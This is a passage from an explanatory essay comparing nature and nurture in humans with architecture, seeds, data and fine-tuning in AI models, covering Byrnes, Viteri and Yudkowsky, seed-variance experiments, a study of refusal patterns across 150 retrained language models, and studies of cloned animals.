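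Miller answered that evolution does not need to locate an idea in the brain. Some jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which in a sense builds a fear of death into their bodies. Turner agreed that evolution has shaped people to avoid death in many such ways. He denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

By this point, little of the dispute concerned behavior genetics. Heritability figures cannot settle the rest, because they include the effects of every route from genes to behavior, however indirect. A gene that changed what a child found rewarding could produce the same twin correlations as a gene that directly specified an attitude.

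Miller's lessons for AI concerned how AI systems could model human values. A system might one day predict some of a person's values from DNA, or use relatives' values as a first guess. If certain values tend to go together for genetic reasons, it could infer the unknown ones from the known ones. If someone's stated values differed from what their genes and family would suggest, the system would have to choose which to serve. Miller did not argue that training must have weak effects on an AI because families have weak effects on children. That argument would also have to assume that training is to a model what parenting is to a child, and shard theory gives a reason to doubt this, since genes supply the reward circuits in people while developers choose the rewards in AI.

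### Byrnes: genes as a reward function

Shard theory takes much of its picture of the brain from Byrnes, who has worked out the comparison with AI in more detail. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his view, which divides the brain into two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem starts like a network with random weights and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, sets the goals and reward signals that shape this learning.

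Byrnes applies the division to machines in a series of essays about AI built on the same principles as the brain. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* explains that the source code of such an AI would have a slot for a reward function, a rule that determines how much reward each situation produces. Evolution filled this slot in people, making pain bad and eating when hungry good, for example, while an AI's programmers could fill it with whatever they liked. The human genome corresponds to the learning algorithm plus the reward function. Byrnes thinks that even a concern for justice comes ultimately from the inborn rewards, because a learning algorithm will not produce it unaided. If programmers gave the game-playing program MuZero a reward that was always zero, he writes, it would act at random forever.

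This matching helps explain how people could learn their goals and preferences from scratch without those who taught them as children having a large and lasting effect. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that learning from scratch would imply such an effect only under two doubtful assumptions. One is that parents control what a child finds rewarding, even though they cannot see the child's thoughts. The other is that people stop learning when they grow up.

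Suppose that twin sisters have inborn reward functions that make company unusually pleasant, and that one is adopted by a sociable family and the other by a reclusive one. At ten, the first has many friends and the second mostly reads alone. After leaving home, both try out different jobs, flatmates and towns. The second sister discovers how much she enjoys company, and by thirty she is about as sociable as the first. The first sister's adoptive brother, who has always found crowds tiring, has settled into a quiet life. A researcher who studied many such families would find a high A and a C near zero. Yet all three people learned their habits. Their genes influenced how rewarding they found company but did not encode the habits themselves.

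In his reply to Miller, Byrnes gave a version of the usual explanation for why heritability rises with age. He argued that a sheltered girl cannot adopt an idea until she comes across it, even if her inborn rewards would make it appealing.

Genes can also affect character indirectly, as in the imagined society that mistreats red-haired children. A comment on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* suggests that someone whose genes make him small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may therefore learn to be anxious even if his reward function is ordinary.

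Byrnes admits that some things learned in childhood do stick, such as regional accents and certain phobias. Another comment argues more generally that early experience influences which ways of living a person ever tries, and that a lifetime may be too short to get to the others. If so, some effects of upbringing should last, and the evidence on politics suggests that some do. Byrnes's case for lifelong learning also rests partly on the fading of parental influence, which is one of the things he wants to explain. His more independent evidence is that most American adults once opposed gay marriage and later came to accept it, which could not have happened so quickly if people kept their childhood attitudes.

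This matching requires moving initialization out of the genes. On Byrnes's account, the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, so it would differ even between identical twins. A network's random starting weights correspond to that wiring. Two networks with the same code and rewards but different seeds therefore correspond to identical twins, and the difference between their starting weights belongs to E.

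Byrnes compares writing a reward function to the work of evolution rather than that of a parent, which groups rewards with genes. Developers, by contrast, often speak of reinforcement learning as teaching, as Turing did.

How far the matching applies to language models is less clear. Byrnes leaves them out of his series because, in his view, they get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and nothing in biology learns quite that way. A child says she is hungry because she is hungry, whereas a pretrained network produces those words where a person would probably have written them. Developers now also train language models extensively with rewards, which gives the matching something to apply to, but by that stage the network, unlike a newborn, has already absorbed a vast range of human habits from text.

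Other researchers think that genes contribute more than a reward function and a way of learning. In a piece about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reports the neuroscientist Tony Zador's view that such programs still needed to learn some basic facts of life, and that they lacked a genome formed by millions of years of evolution. Byrnes complains that Zador, in his work on innateness, treats the brain as a single unit and does not consider that the cortex and the brainstem may differ greatly in how much they learn.

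### Viteri's case for nurture

Viteri's 2023 essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* has almost the opposite emphasis. He counts transistors, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights) and the transformer (the architecture behind most language models) as an AI's nature, and the training data and training procedure as its nurture. He argues that nurture matters more for a sufficiently capable AI. The two categories overlap, since gradient descent is part of any training procedure. But the choice of rewards seems to fall under nurture for Viteri, whereas for Byrnes it is the core of nature.

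Viteri's first argument starts from the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI has advanced mainly through general methods that use more computing power, rather than through knowledge that programmers built in. If that is right, the amount of computation and the data should matter more than the details of a design. He notes that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's weights. He also expects that GPT-3 and an older, recurrent network would behave much alike if both predicted text equally well.

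Experimenters could test that last claim by training two architectures on the same corpus, the counterpart of raising adoptive siblings together. The claim isn't obviously true. Two networks can have the same average error but make their errors in different places, and a small difference in average error could hide a large difference in a rare kind of behavior, such as lying. Knowledge of Rome is also an example that favors the claim, because nearly all of it has to come from the data. How readily a model gives way to an insistent user may depend on much besides the data.

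His second argument is that minds which work well tend to resemble one another. Different image-recognition networks, for example, learn to detect curves. Viteri thinks values may converge too, because they are made of concepts. He imagines a world in which octopuses invented the transformer. They would first have needed computers, factories and a global economy, and to build those they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale. He therefore expects their values to be reasonably human.

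But this argument doesn't favor nurture. The octopuses would have had a different biology and an entirely different history, so if they still ended up with our values, neither would have mattered much. Convergence reduces the differences that come from data as well as those that come from design. Viteri doesn't rely on convergence for safety. He expects AI to become powerful before it becomes wise, and concludes that alignment researchers should think of themselves as good parents.

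### A rock, a chess program and a lever

Viteri's essay opens with an AI whose training resembles a human childhood in every relevant way, perhaps with a loving mother and playmates. In the comments, Byrnes asked what sort of AI this was, since a rock raised by a loving family would still do nothing. When Viteri answered that he meant an AI, Byrnes described one that wanders around the family home until it finds a chess set, then spends ten years playing against itself with the algorithm of AlphaZero, a program that learns games through self-play. This is undoubtedly an AI, and it lives in the same house as the children, but it will only ever learn chess.

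A child plays with other children because she wants to, and Byrnes argued that this desire comes from her brain. An AI without this desire would not have a human-like childhood even in identical surroundings. If programmers built the desire in, it would count as nature rather than upbringing. He made a similar point about language. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a grammatical sign language without having observed one, and Byrnes doubted that networks with random weights would do this without first learning from human language. Viteri thought they might, given the right tasks and a way to communicate, but he had no demonstration.

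Viteri accepted that programmers must build something into an AI, but he thought a little would be enough. He outlined a "kindergarten phase" in which language models exchange messages while each learns to predict its own stream of text. A model that was honest and informative would get useful messages in return, so this phase should favor cooperation. Byrnes replied that models trained on the internet already imitate people, and that children don't become human by that route.

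Byrnes's last example was a machine that exactly copied the brain of a human sociopath. Even if a kind family raised it from infancy and sent it to school, it might grow up to hurt people for fun. Viteri agreed and narrowed his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence. He added that "matters more" still needed a precise meaning, and wondered how often people with excellent upbringings turn out selfish. Byrnes pointed to the twin and adoption studies and noted that cruel people can be highly competent.

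Much of this disagreement comes from imagining different populations. Byrnes holds the home constant and varies what is raised in it, from a rock to a chess program to a child, so nature accounts for nearly all the differences. Viteri mostly has in mind language models that share an architecture and a way of learning, so design hardly varies and data must account for more. Each makes one cause look weak by limiting how much it varies, an effect called range restriction. Byrnes's examples establish that the right surroundings are not enough for just any machine, but they don't show that data matters little once developers have settled on a machine that learns from it.

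In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had already made a point similar to Byrnes's, which he called the detached lever fallacy. In a science-fiction story that someone had described to him, a captain pries off the lever that makes an alien ship pass through solid matter, takes it back to his own ship, and finds that it works there too. Yudkowsky thought that people who hoped to make an AI kind by giving it kind parents were making the captain's mistake. Loving care is a lever that works on children because evolution has built the machinery that responds to it.

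This machinery is easy to overlook because all human children have it, while parents visibly differ. Yudkowsky compared it to the machinery of an animal that grows thick fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one that is always furry, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it, even though the cold seems to produce the fur. He argued that, likewise, an AI that was always nice would be easier to program than one that became nice if people raised it well. When the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would not still depend on its environment, Yudkowsky agreed that it would, but in a way its programmers had determined.

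Part of his argument is outdated. He supposed that programmers would have to build human-like emotional responses into an AI explicitly, but language models acquire many such patterns from human text without anyone writing rules for them. His general point still applies to these models, because text has this effect only because the network's task is to predict it. The same text would have no such effect on AlphaZero.

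### The base model as inheritance

The proposals so far all start from the beginning of training, but most people who train a language model fine-tune a finished base model. For them, the base model's architecture, initialization, pretraining corpus, and the chance effects of its training are all inherited. They can choose among base models, but they can't change how they were made. On this view, copies of one base model are identical twins, and fine-tuning is their upbringing.

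The exchange with Byrnes led Viteri to suggest that humans might be "just a particular kind of pre-trained", which could explain why people need so much less data than language models. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that evolution tunes the cortex for useful behavior before birth, much as pretraining tunes a network before fine-tuning. Byrnes rejects this in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* because he thinks the cortex starts from random connections.

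Even if he is wrong about the cortex, a base model and a genome pass on different kinds of inheritance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it would fit in 0.75 gigabytes. The weights of OPEN-1B, Gensyn's small model, take up about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and leading models are far larger. As Harris pointed out, the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, whereas a base model's weights specify every connection in its network. The weights also contain much of what people learn only after birth, such as languages, historical facts, and familiarity with thousands of moral arguments.

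A team that pretrains a model and then post-trains it may regard both stages as upbringing. A company that downloads the resulting model and fine-tunes it again may regard both of those stages as part of the model's "nature." Human genes are fixed at conception, but a model has no single moment that separates what it inherits from what happens to it afterward.

The proposal suits the practical question of how much fine-tuning can change, and researchers can test it by giving different base models the same fine-tuning. But it combines causes that the other proposals separate. If two base models behave differently after the same fine-tuning, the comparison alone can't show whether the cause is their architecture, training text or random seeds.

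### One set of refusals, several answers

A result can reverse depending on which parts of an AI are matched to genes and which to upbringing. Suppose a developer pretrains two base models with the same architecture and starting weights but different text. She makes two copies of each model, then trains one copy with a reward that penalizes harmful answers heavily and the other with a more lenient reward. She gives all four models the same borderline requests repeatedly and records how often each refuses.

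| | Strict reward | Lenient reward |
|---|---|---|
| First corpus | 80% | 60% |
| Second corpus | 50% | 30% |

The average refusal rate is 55%. The choice of corpus moves a model's rate 15 points above or below that average, and the choice of reward moves it 10 points. Squaring these gives variances of 225 and 100, so the corpus accounts for 69% of the variance in refusals and the reward for 31%. How much of the variance counts as nature depends on what is taken to correspond to genes.

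| Matching | What counts as nature | Nature's share |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | The structure of the child machine | 0% |
| Byrnes, extended to language models | The learning algorithm and the reward | 31% |
| Viteri | Transistors, gradient descent, the transformer | 0% |
| Fine-tuner's view | The whole base model | 69% |

Byrnes and the fine-tuner divide the variance in opposite ways, even though they would agree on every refusal rate. If the two base models had learned from the same text and differed only in their random seeds, and the refusal rates were the same as before, the fine-tuner would still attribute 69% of the variance to inheritance, while under Byrnes's matching that share would be chance.

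## The same training repeated with new random seeds

Researchers have measured how differently a model behaves when it is trained again with a new random seed, at first using small networks and later language models of up to a billion weights. None of the proposals for matching models to people specifies how large this difference will be.

### How a small difference grows

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed every source of chance from the training of an image classifier. They trained it up to a chosen step, copied it, slightly altered the copy's weights, and trained both networks to the end on the same pictures in the same order. At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to produce two different networks. After 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth the size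 of the initial weights to matter.

Two networks with different weights can still be the same solution. To test for this, the researchers blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured each blend's error. If both networks lie in one valley of the error landscape, the blends should do about as well as the originals, but they did much worse. The order of a network's neurons doesn't affect what it does, but a mismatch in order can also spoil a blend, so the researchers reordered the neurons to match as closely as they could, which didn't help. The networks' internal responses to the same pictures also differed, so they had probably learned different things.

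Small differences between copies can grow because each correction depends on the current weights. Two copies with slightly different weights receive slightly different corrections, which may push them further apart. Suppose a network has a single weight w and an error of (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and peaks between them at w = 0. Each training step moves w downhill by a tenth of the slope. A copy that starts at 0.001 gets close to 1 in about 25 steps, while a copy that starts at −0.001 gets close to −1. At first the gap between them grows by 40% per step. But once a copy has reached 0.5, moving it by 0.002 doesn't change where it ends up, because it stays on the same side of 0.

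Real networks have far more weights and valleys, and their copies don't separate so simply. Kwok and colleagues did not find the exponential growth in the gap between copies that they would expect from a simple chaotic system, and they leave the actual rate unexplained. Networks were more stable when they were wider and shallower, or when training began with smaller steps, but even combining these measures did not remove the instability at the start of training.

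Rounding alone can set this process off in a language model. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started training a 1-billion-weight model three times with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. The runs' weights differed by about 0.00025% after one step and about 2% after 100 steps. The researchers also compared a complete rerun of 69,369 steps with the original. The distance between them was 86% of the distance between two runs with different seeds by step 2,500, and 94% by the end.

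Some features of the initial weights can still have a lasting effect on a network, depending on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the initial weights in small image classifiers. With plain gradient descent in small steps, accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network had learned its training pictures almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data did not narrow the range. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. Developers usually train language models with a close relative of Adam, so the effect may be small in them. But Das and colleagues varied the size of the weights rather than the random draw, and two networks with equally large initial weights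 can still behave differently.

### Suites of retrained language models

Research on seeds in language models began with BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that fills in missing words. Chang and colleagues summarize this early work. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2020 that models differing only in a seed handled unfamiliar kinds of examples differently, and other studies found that such models could reach nearly the same accuracy while disagreeing on individual answers. MultiBERTs, a suite of models from 2022, also repeated the pretraining with new seeds. Changing the pretraining seed shifted measures of social bias, but on ordinary language tasks it changed the answers less than changing the fine-tuning seed did.

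The PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025, extended this approach to models that predict the next token. The suite has ten separately trained models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models from five seeds at each size. Its measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give the same probabilities and becomes large when one gives high probability to tokens that the other makes very unlikely.

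The models did not simply drift apart or grow together. They went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token according to how common it is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that fit the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | The same, with better use of distant text | Falls slowly in larger models |

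Prediction error fell throughout, even while the models were becoming less alike. This is possible because models that ignore the preceding text and always favor common words agree closely but predict badly. Once they start using the text, they improve in different ways. The models had stopped diverging sharply by step 2,000 of 143,000, or 1.4% of training. In the image classifiers, too, small changes mattered most at the very start of training, though the two experiments measured different things.

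After that, larger models grew similar again faster, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had begun. The models became more similar on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less so on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended further apart than they started. The meaning of a model's answer depends more on nouns and verbs than on articles, so an average over all tokens probably makes retrained models look more alike than they are in use.

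The PolyPythias also include six models at the 160-million size meant to separate the effect of initialization from that of data order. Three "weight-seed" models were described as having new initial weights and the original data order, and three "data-seed" models as having the original weights and new data orders. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked the saved weights and found that the weight-seed models did not differ in initialization. Their weights were unrelated to those of the original model, Pythia-160M, at step 0 but matched them exactly by step 1, which suggests that something had reset them.

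Tang and colleagues checked that training had continued from the reset weights by looking at the entries for tokens that never occur in the data. Training shrinks these entries but does not change their direction. In the finished models, they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as in the reset weights.

The weight-seed models were therefore accidental reruns of Pythia-160M. Their own seeds affected training only through the optimizer, Adam, which keeps a running average of recent corrections and had kept one from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the models' weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order. This small disturbance at the first step was probably enough to cause the difference, though rounding and hardware may have added to it. Anyone who used the weight-seed models to estimate the effect of initialization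 will have measured the effect of this disturbance instead.

The data-seed models also used data orders that did not match their description. The flaws probably don't affect the comparison by Fehlauer and colleagues, who used models meant to differ in both initial weights and data order. Tang and colleagues confirmed that three of these models, at the 160-million size, had different initial weights. When they trained replacements for the faulty models, they found that two versions of the same training software reduced the step size on different schedules, so runs with nominally identical settings were trained slightly differently.

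### Initialization and data order do not simply add up

*Pre-training under infinite compute* found that varying both initialization and data order spread out the final prediction error only slightly more than varying either one. The ACE model adds variances, so the standard deviations must first be squared. The resulting variances, in units of 0.00001, are 5.78 for initialization alone, 5.20 for data order alone and 6.74 for both. If the two causes acted separately, varying both would give the sum, 10.98, but the measured variance is only about three fifths of that.

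The shortfall makes sense if some of the effect belongs to particular combinations of initialization and data order. Call the separate effect of initialization I, that of data order D, and that of their combination X. When only the initialization varies, each new initialization also makes a new combination with the fixed data order, so the measured variance is I + X. The same reasoning applies when only the data order varies. Adding the two results therefore counts X twice:

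I + X = 5.78

D + X = 5.20

I + D + X = 6.74

Solving these gives I = 1.54, D = 0.96 and X = 4.24. On these figures, particular combinations of initialization and data order account for 63% of the variance, initialization alone for 23% and data order alone for 14%. Yang and Park similarly found that success in their tiny networks depended on the specific pairing of the two.

A cause can therefore strongly affect models without making those that share it very similar. Varying only the initialization produces 86% as much variance as varying everything, but the errors of two models with the same initialization and different data orders would correlate at only about 0.23. Twin researchers look for resemblance, so a twin study of these models would find a rather small effect of initialization.

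These figures are rough, however, because each condition had only five runs. If final errors follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation when both causes vary could be between about 0.005 and 0.024, which easily includes the 0.0105 expected from simple addition. So the calculation is a reason to doubt additivity but doesn't disprove it.

The same work gives stronger evidence that models with nearly equal errors make different predictions. The researchers averaged the outputs of several models trained with different seeds. A single 300-million-weight model has an error of about 3.6 on their fitted curve, and they estimate that averaging ever more models of this size would bring the error down to 3.34. Averaging identical models would change nothing, so the improvement comes from different mistakes partly cancelling. The improvement is about 30 times the standard deviation between single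 runs. Varying only the initialization or only the data order gave most of this benefit.

### A twin study of 150 models

Prediction error measures skill rather than character. Chang and colleagues tested something closer to character, which is whether models trained alike refuse the same requests. They started from DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on 25 data recipes, all with the same architecture. For each recipe, the collection includes three base models with 1 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different pretraining seed.

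Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They post-trained each base model twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 adversarial requests 20 times, and a separate AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave each model a list of 3,212 rates, one for how often it failed to refuse each request.

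For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two lists. It is high if both models often fail to refuse the same requests. After a correction for noise, the averages were as follows.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, and so the same base model | 0.984 |
| Only a data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Using a different pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, pairs from the same pretraining run had the highest correlation, followed by pairs from different runs on the same data, then pairs with different data recipes.

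These correlations are calculated differently from those in human twin studies. Psychologists measure one trait in many pairs of twins, and pairs of strangers would correlate at zero. Chang and colleagues measured each pair of models on many requests. Even unrelated models correlate at 0.779 because some requests are easier to refuse than others for almost any model, and because all 150 models had the same architecture and post-training examples. Falconer's formulas don't apply to these correlations, and the differences between them are more informative than their size.

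For 1,212 of the requests, the researchers could estimate and subtract effects common to many requests. This increased the gap in agreement between pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525. These effects had caused much of the agreement between unrelated models, which made it harder to see how distinctive each pretraining run was.

The correction for noise matters because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model fails to refuse a request half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. To measure the noise, Chang and colleagues calculated every model's rates separately from its odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. From the agreement between the two halves they worked out the model's reliability, ρ, which is the correlation one would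 expect between two full sets of 20 answers from the same model. The corrected correlation between models a and b is then:

corrected r = r / √(ρa × ρb)

For the most closely studied recipe, models with the same base model had an uncorrected correlation of 0.930, and reliabilities were around 0.944. The corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.944 = 0.985, so most of the apparent difference between these models was noise. For pairs that shared only this recipe, the correction raised the correlation from 0.767 to about 0.81, so most of their difference was real. Twelve models also went through post-training again with the same seeds. Each repeat should behave identically to its original, and the corrected correlation between them was 0.9999.

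This correction removes the noise from sampling answers but not any mistakes by the judge. The judge often counted a refusal as a failure to refuse. It put the average failure rate at 53%, while a hand audit suggested 28%. If it made the same mistakes on similarly worded answers from related models, it could make those models look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Models with the same base model still agreed more than models that shared only a recipe, by 0.156 on the researchers' labels and 0.203 on the judge's. With so few models and answers, the true difference on the researchers' labels could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.29, but it is probably above zero.

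The gap also appeared with a different set of safety examples, and in smaller models. For one recipe it was 0.204 with 150 million weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with a billion. The smaller gap at the largest size would fit the finding that larger PolyPythias grow more alike late in training, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. It is also unclear how large the gap would be in leading models, which have far more weights.

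A model's pattern of refusals was distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs, looked for the closest match among the models with the other post-training seed, and found the right run every time. A similar search for the data recipe, using a base model that had played no part in building the reference patterns, succeeded for 24 of 50 models. Guessing would succeed for one in 25, so the pattern also reflects the recipe, though less distinctly.

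### Training again from the same seed

Models built on the same base model share a pretraining seed, but they also share everything else that happened during that run. To separate the seed's effect from the rest, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed. The reruns had the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, so only hardware, software and rounding could differ.

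Models from different runs with this seed correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same recipe, pairs from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and pairs with the same base model correlated at 0.985. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. The move to new hardware and software was not the main reason the rest of the gap remained, because the two reruns used the same kind of equipment and still correlated with each other at only 0.851.

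Even the small rise from 0.814 to 0.844 may be partly luck. The reported margins of error account for the choice of requests but not the choice of base models. The recipe had only three original base models, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless requests the order reversed, with models from the same seed correlating at 0.819 and models from different seeds at 0.851.

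The researchers also trained two models that each combined the initialization of one original run with the data order of another. Pairs of models that shared neither correlated at 0.823, and pairs that shared only the initialization or only the data order correlated at 0.822. Any benefit from sharing just one was too small to detect. For this one recipe, at least, changing the initialization changes a model's pattern of refusals, but keeping the same initialization isn't enough to preserve it.

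The invented ridge helps explain how this can happen. A network's starting point affects which valley it ends up in, but near a ridge, so does every small push it receives along the way. Networks that start at the same point can therefore end up in different valleys if the pushes differ. This agrees with the rough calculation from prediction error, in which most of the variance belonged to particular combinations. Even the reruns, which shared the whole combination, diverged, evidently because the rounding errors were large enough to matter.

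These results depend on what one counts as identical twins. Chang and colleagues call two models "MZ twins" if they have the same base model, reasoning that such models share everything they inherit. That definition is sensible for their study, which is about what tests on one released model reveal about others. But human twins share only a starting point and go through all of their development separately, while these models were trained on 100 billion tokens as a single network and separated only for the last stage. They resemble a grown woman and her exact copy who take the same short course with the lessons in a different order, so it is hardly surprising that they remain alike.

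Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks being fine-tuned can also withstand far larger changes to their weights than new networks can, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable again. The correlation of 0.984 therefore shows that reordering the post-training examples has little effect on which requests a finished base model will later refuse, not that a common starting point makes models similar.

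Pairs of same-seed reruns, with a correlation of 0.844, are the closest counterpart to identical twins raised in one home. They shared even more than human twins do, since they were trained on the same data in the same order. Pairs that shared only an initialization and a recipe are a looser counterpart, because their data orders differed as twins' experiences do. These pairs were no more alike than pairs that shared only the recipe. If initialization is part of a model's genes, its contribution to A is close to zero for the pattern of refusals. The study can't estimate the contribution of the other part, architecture, because every model of a given size had the same one.

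### How often models fail to refuse

The data recipe, which has seemed to matter little so far, matters much more for how often a model fails to refuse adversarial requests overall. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failure rates over all 3,212 requests, adjusted for the judge's errors, and divided the variance among the 150 models by source. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%.

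The correlations can be converted into similar shares. Unrelated models correlate at 0.779, which leaves 0.221 to explain. Sharing a recipe adds 0.032, sharing a pretraining run adds another 0.173, and the remaining 0.016 is attributed to the post-training seed. Dividing each by 0.221 gives the first column below. The conversion is rough because it assumes that the three influences are additive and that all models' rates vary equally across requests.

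| Source of difference | Which requests a model fails to refuse | How often it fails to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

The two columns can differ because a correlation does not depend on a model's overall level. Suppose one model fails to refuse three requests 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another fails 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Their rates correlate perfectly, although the second model is 20 points worse on each request. A third model with rates of 50%, 30% and 10% has the same average as the first, but their rates have a correlation of −1.

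Averaging also makes small, consistent effects easier to see than large, erratic ones. Suppose a data recipe raises the failure rate on every request by 3 points, while each pretraining run shifts the rate on each request by about 15 points in a random direction. On any one request, the run matters far more. But over some 3,000 requests, these random shifts nearly cancel, so the run typically moves the average by only about 0.3 points, while the recipe still moves it by 3. Real pretraining runs also have consistent effects, since they account for about a third of the variance in the overall rate, but averaging removes much of the difference between runs.

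Human personality scores are more like this overall rate than the pattern. A questionnaire adds up answers to many questions, so two people can get the same score for anxiety while worrying about different things. The second column is therefore the better one to compare with twin studies of personality, and the developers' choice of data has the largest share in that column. The first column may matter more to someone who wants to know how a model will handle a particular kind of request.

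The shares in the second column are uncertain. With only 25 recipes, the plausible range is 12% to 70% for the recipe's share and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run's share, so the run could matter more than the recipe. A more varied or more uniform set of recipes would also change the shares. All the recipes concern pretraining data, and every model in the main study learned to refuse from the same examples, so the variance does not reflect differences in how developers teach refusal.

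Chance variation in pretraining is large enough to mislead people who compare data recipes. A single model's overall failure rate, as scored by the judge, typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, nearly as much as the recipes' averages differed from each other (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons gave the opposite order from the full set of six models per recipe. Using three base models per recipe, each with one post-training seed, would reduce the typical error to 2.0 points.

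## Cloned animals raised alike, compared with retrained networks

Genetically identical laboratory animals are a closer match than identical twins for networks trained with different seeds, partly because researchers can control how the animals are raised. Some strains of mice and rats are so inbred that their members are practically clones, and a few species clone themselves naturally. Researchers can give these animals the same food, light and housing and measure how much they still differ.

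### What remains after standardization

Laboratories tried for decades to make animals uniform by standardizing their surroundings. Klaus Gärtner, who experimented on rats, mice and cattle, reported in 1990 that this had achieved little. *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the 'Gloomy Prospect'* (Davey Smith, 2011) reports that inbred laboratory rats varied almost as much as wild rats, whose surroundings differed far more.

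Gärtner also tested whether the womb was responsible. He split embryos at the eight-cell stage and placed the two halves in different surrogate mothers. Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024) report in *What makes each of us unique?* that genes and shared environment left 70–80% of the variance in body weight unexplained. Plomin adds that mouse twins from split embryos were equally alike whether they developed in the same womb or in different ones. Gärtner concluded that a "third component" was involved besides genes and environment.

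Biologists often call chance variation in how a body grows "developmental noise". Leao and colleagues give an example from grasshoppers that reproduce by cloning. The number of certain large nerve cells in their visual system depends strongly on their genes, but even among clones the positions of these cells vary by several hundred micrometers.

Gärtner found his third component by subtraction, so it includes every influence he could not see. *The presence of bifurcations as a 'third component of individual differences'* (2012), a commentary on his paper, notes that some differences would remain anyway because nobody can control an experiment completely. Bifurcations, named in the title, are another possible source. At a bifurcation, a tiny difference sends development down one of two paths, much as it would on the ridge between two valleys in a network's error landscape.

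The size of the leftover share also depends on what else varies. Davey Smith reproduces figures from the geneticist Sewall Wright's study of coat patterns in guinea pigs. In an ordinary stock, heredity accounted for 40% of the variance and influences that littermates did not share for 52%. In an inbred strain, heredity accounted for none and the unshared influences for 89%. Chance may not have had a stronger effect in the inbred strain, since it already made up 52 of the 60 points not due to heredity in the ordinary stock, or 87%. Likewise, if every network in an experiment has the same architecture and data, chance will account for all the variance, however small the differences between the networks are.

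### Mice and fish

Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred female mice in one large enclosure for three months. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints their paper with annotations. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers calculated how evenly each mouse covered the territory, so a mouse that ran back and forth in one corner scored low, however far it ran. They added up the scores over four periods of 24 days. The variance of these cumulative scores grew 22-fold between the first period and the last.

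Part of that growth is automatic, since the gaps between the totals would have grown fourfold, and their variance sixteenfold, even if every mouse had kept its early habits. But a mouse's roaming in the first period did not reliably predict how fast its total grew afterwards, so most of the final differences must have emerged during the experiment. Mice that explored more evenly also had more new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The correlation was 0.46, which doesn't show whether exploring produced the cells or the reverse. The mice also lived together, so they may have made one another different.

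Experiments with Amazon mollies avoid this last problem. These small fish are all female and give birth to clones that need no care, so researchers can isolate the young at birth. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) compared 94 mollies. Some lived alone from birth, while others first spent 7 or 28 days in a group. At seven weeks, each fish swam in the same arena on four separate days. Stable differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variance in how far they swam, and early time in a group made no detectable difference to that share. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish, but the corrected analysis gave the same main results.

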